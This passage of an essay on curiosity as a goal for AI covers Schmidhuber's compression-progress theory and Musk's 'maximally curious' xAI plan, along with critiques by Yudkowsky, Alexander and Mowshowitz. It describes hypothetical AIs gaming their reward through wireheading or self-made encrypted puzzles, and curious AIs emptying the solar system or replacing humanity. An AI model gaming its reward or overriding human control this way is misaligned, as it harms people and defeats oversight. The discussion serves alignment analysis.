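| Keep the old drive | 90 | 20 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Stop valuing discovery | 100 | 5 | 100 | 102.5 | 105 |
| Value discovery but plan for it better | 95 | 20 | 95 | 105 | 115 |

If *w* is zero, the drive is only a habit or a tool, and the robot should get rid of it. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly have this case in mind. If *w* is 0.5 or 1, the robot should replace the old drive with a calculation but keep valuing discovery. It would give up that value too only if *w* were below a third, because the extra tidying would then be worth more than the lost discoveries. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a robot that keeps the value, since they say the pressure towards efficiency applies to AIs that don't already prefer the emotional way of doing things.

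Self-removal therefore offers an owner little protection, because it is most likely when curiosity is only a weak terminal goal or isn't one at all. If the robot values discovery highly, the redesign makes it better at pursuing discovery, which its owner never asked for.

An agent that cares about its future reward signal has a reason to keep a curiosity module that gives it bonus reward. It would get even more reward by making the module give the maximum bonus all the time, which would be wireheading. If a drive only ever adds a penalty, the agent has a reason to delete it. For example, a robot that wants only to minimise its total discomfort signal has a reason to delete its low-battery gauge, at least until it considers what will happen when the battery runs out. A robot that cares about the actual state of its battery would leave the gauge alone.

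These arguments assume an agent that can understand its own goals and change them, and does so consistently. People have drives they wish they didn't have, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that a drive is separate from whatever makes a mind approve of it. An AI could have a persistent tendency to explore that its own planning process rates as a hindrance. It would then have a reason to remove the tendency but might not know how.

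### Schmidhuber's compression progress

Some people hope that curiosity would make a powerful AI safer. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose early papers helped found artificial curiosity, described his later theory in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. In the talk's title, he called compression progress the principle behind curiosity, art, science and humour, as The New Atlantis (2009) reported. A compressor stores data in fewer bits by finding patterns in it. If a new idea lets an agent store what it has seen in 400 bits instead of 700, the agent earns a reward of 300. Science fits the theory well because a good law of nature summarises many observations.

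This reward has advantages over simpler kinds of curiosity. The agent earns nothing from random noise, which can't be compressed, or from familiar things, which it has already compressed, so it should move on from both and look for patterns it can still learn. The formula is also short and doesn't depend on any culture's idea of what is good.

By Yudkowsky's account, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the goal for an advanced AI, and Yudkowsky objected from the audience that an agent could manufacture its own discoveries. It could build a device that encrypts a long string of 1s with a secret key and later reveals the key. Suppose the string has a million digits and the key has 256. Before the reveal, the output looks random and takes about a million bits to store. Afterwards, the agent needs only the key and a short program, perhaps 1,000 bits in all, so its reward is the saving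 of about 999,000 bits. The device then picks a new key and starts again. Yudkowsky repeated the story in a Stanford talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*.

The trick wouldn't work on an agent with unlimited computing power, which could try every possible key at once and find the string of 1s before the reveal. The key would then bring no progress. But no real machine could search all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. A designer could rule out puzzles that the agent sets for itself, but would need a definition of them that didn't also rule out mathematics and laboratory experiments.

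The objection shows that the highest score may lie somewhere the designer never considered, which becomes more dangerous as agents get better at searching. Compression progress could still be useful for training, and ordinary agents may not find this loophole. Yudkowsky generalised the objection in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), arguing that simple designs aren't enough to make a superintelligence beneficial and that it would need to learn human values in detail.

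Schmidhuber has also predicted how curious AIs would treat people. The headline of a 2017 interview in The Hindu quotes him as saying they will be "very interested in us". But on the Lex Fridman Podcast he said they would be fascinated by life at first and lose interest once they understood it, and that other AIs would then be their best source of new information. In BCG's interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he compared people to ants. Humans are smarter than ants but haven't set out to kill them, and all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people.

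This is some reason not to expect deliberate extermination. It gives less reason to expect that AIs would leave people the land, energy and other things both could use, since people destroy ants' nests when they want to build on them. Curiosity would also stop protecting people if the AIs lost interest in them. Schmidhuber doesn't promise that curiosity will protect people. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said that attempts to guarantee only friendly AIs "seem doomed", because once the recipe for building AIs is public, users will give them many different goals.

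### Musk's maximally curious AI

Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safety plan when he launched his company xAI in 2023. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity, because a world with people is much more interesting than one without. He preferred this to programming in a moral code, which would require deciding whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI with a moral code might end up pursuing the opposite of what the code prescribed.

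The blogger Scott Alexander criticised the plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) but took the point about morality seriously. Some companies try to give AI exactly their own current values, which is bad for anyone who doesn't share those values and could prevent moral progress even for people who do. People once accepted slavery, and an AI with those values fixed in place might have stopped them from later seeing that it was wrong. A drive to find the truth doesn't favour any group's present opinions. But Alexander saw little evidence for the worry about flipping, and noted that a curious AI could equally flip into one that preferred moon rocks to people.

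His main objection is that a curious AI could find people interesting and still treat them badly. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might decide that simulated people took fewer resources to study than real ones. It might also learn enough about happy people to satisfy its curiosity and move on, as scientists did after building colonies of contented rats.

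The kind of curiosity affects which of these is most likely. An information-gain reward shrinks as the agent learns, so it would give the agent less and less reason to keep people around. A novelty drive might last, but it would favour constant change, which people might not enjoy.

Alexander also doubted that anyone could install the right kind of curiosity. An AI rewarded for curious behaviour might explore the jungles of Guatemala, send probes to the moons of Neptune and pass every test during training, yet have learned to value knowing where every atom in the solar system is. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system. Another AI could pass every test but be curious only about things that already exist. It might stop people from having children, because children would make the world more complicated.

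### The 2026 version

Musk restated the plan in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that to understand the universe, an AI must be curious and must exist, so it will want intelligence to spread. He said it will also want to see where humanity goes. He argued that getting rid of people would free up resources for only slightly more robots, all much the same, and would destroy the information humanity carries.

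This is a better argument than the simple comparison with rocks. Humanity would be a very small part of a civilisation that had spread through the galaxy, so keeping it would take only a small share of the available resources, and the AI could observe humanity's future only by letting it happen. A curious agent that was unsure what it might want to know later would have a reason not to destroy something it couldn't replace.

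Patel asked why the AI wouldn't find other things more interesting than people, since it could make a million different kinds of robot. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that people are safe only if they are more interesting than everything else the AI could do with the same resources, not just more interesting than rocks. Suppose that leaving Earth alone yields 5 units of interest a year, turning it into rocks yields 1, and filling it with specially designed creatures yields 8. An AI that maximises interest would choose the creatures. Musk's point about cost helps if the AI has plenty of other planets, but the AI would still have a reason to replace people on this one.

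Mowshowitz also notes that understanding the universe and finding it interesting are different goals. An AI that wanted to know where humanity will go could settle the question most easily by stopping humanity from going anywhere.

Patel also objected that people can seek the truth in one area without having good values, citing Soviet and Nazi physicists who made real discoveries. Musk replied that scientists stuck in such a system don't necessarily believe in it. That may be true, but it doesn't show that good physics leads to concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more bluntly that happy, healthy, free people aren't an efficient way to produce truths. They also cite xAI's chatbot Grok as evidence that instructions don't reliably create the intended values. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after it was instructed not to avoid politically incorrect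 claims if they were well supported.

Musk told Patel that he was talking only about probabilities and that trying was better than not trying. He also said that people shouldn't expect to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, which makes the choice of values more important. Faced with the same danger, Alexander would instead start by building AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be maximally curious and then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. Under Musk's plan, somebody still chooses the AI's goal but may not be able to change it later.
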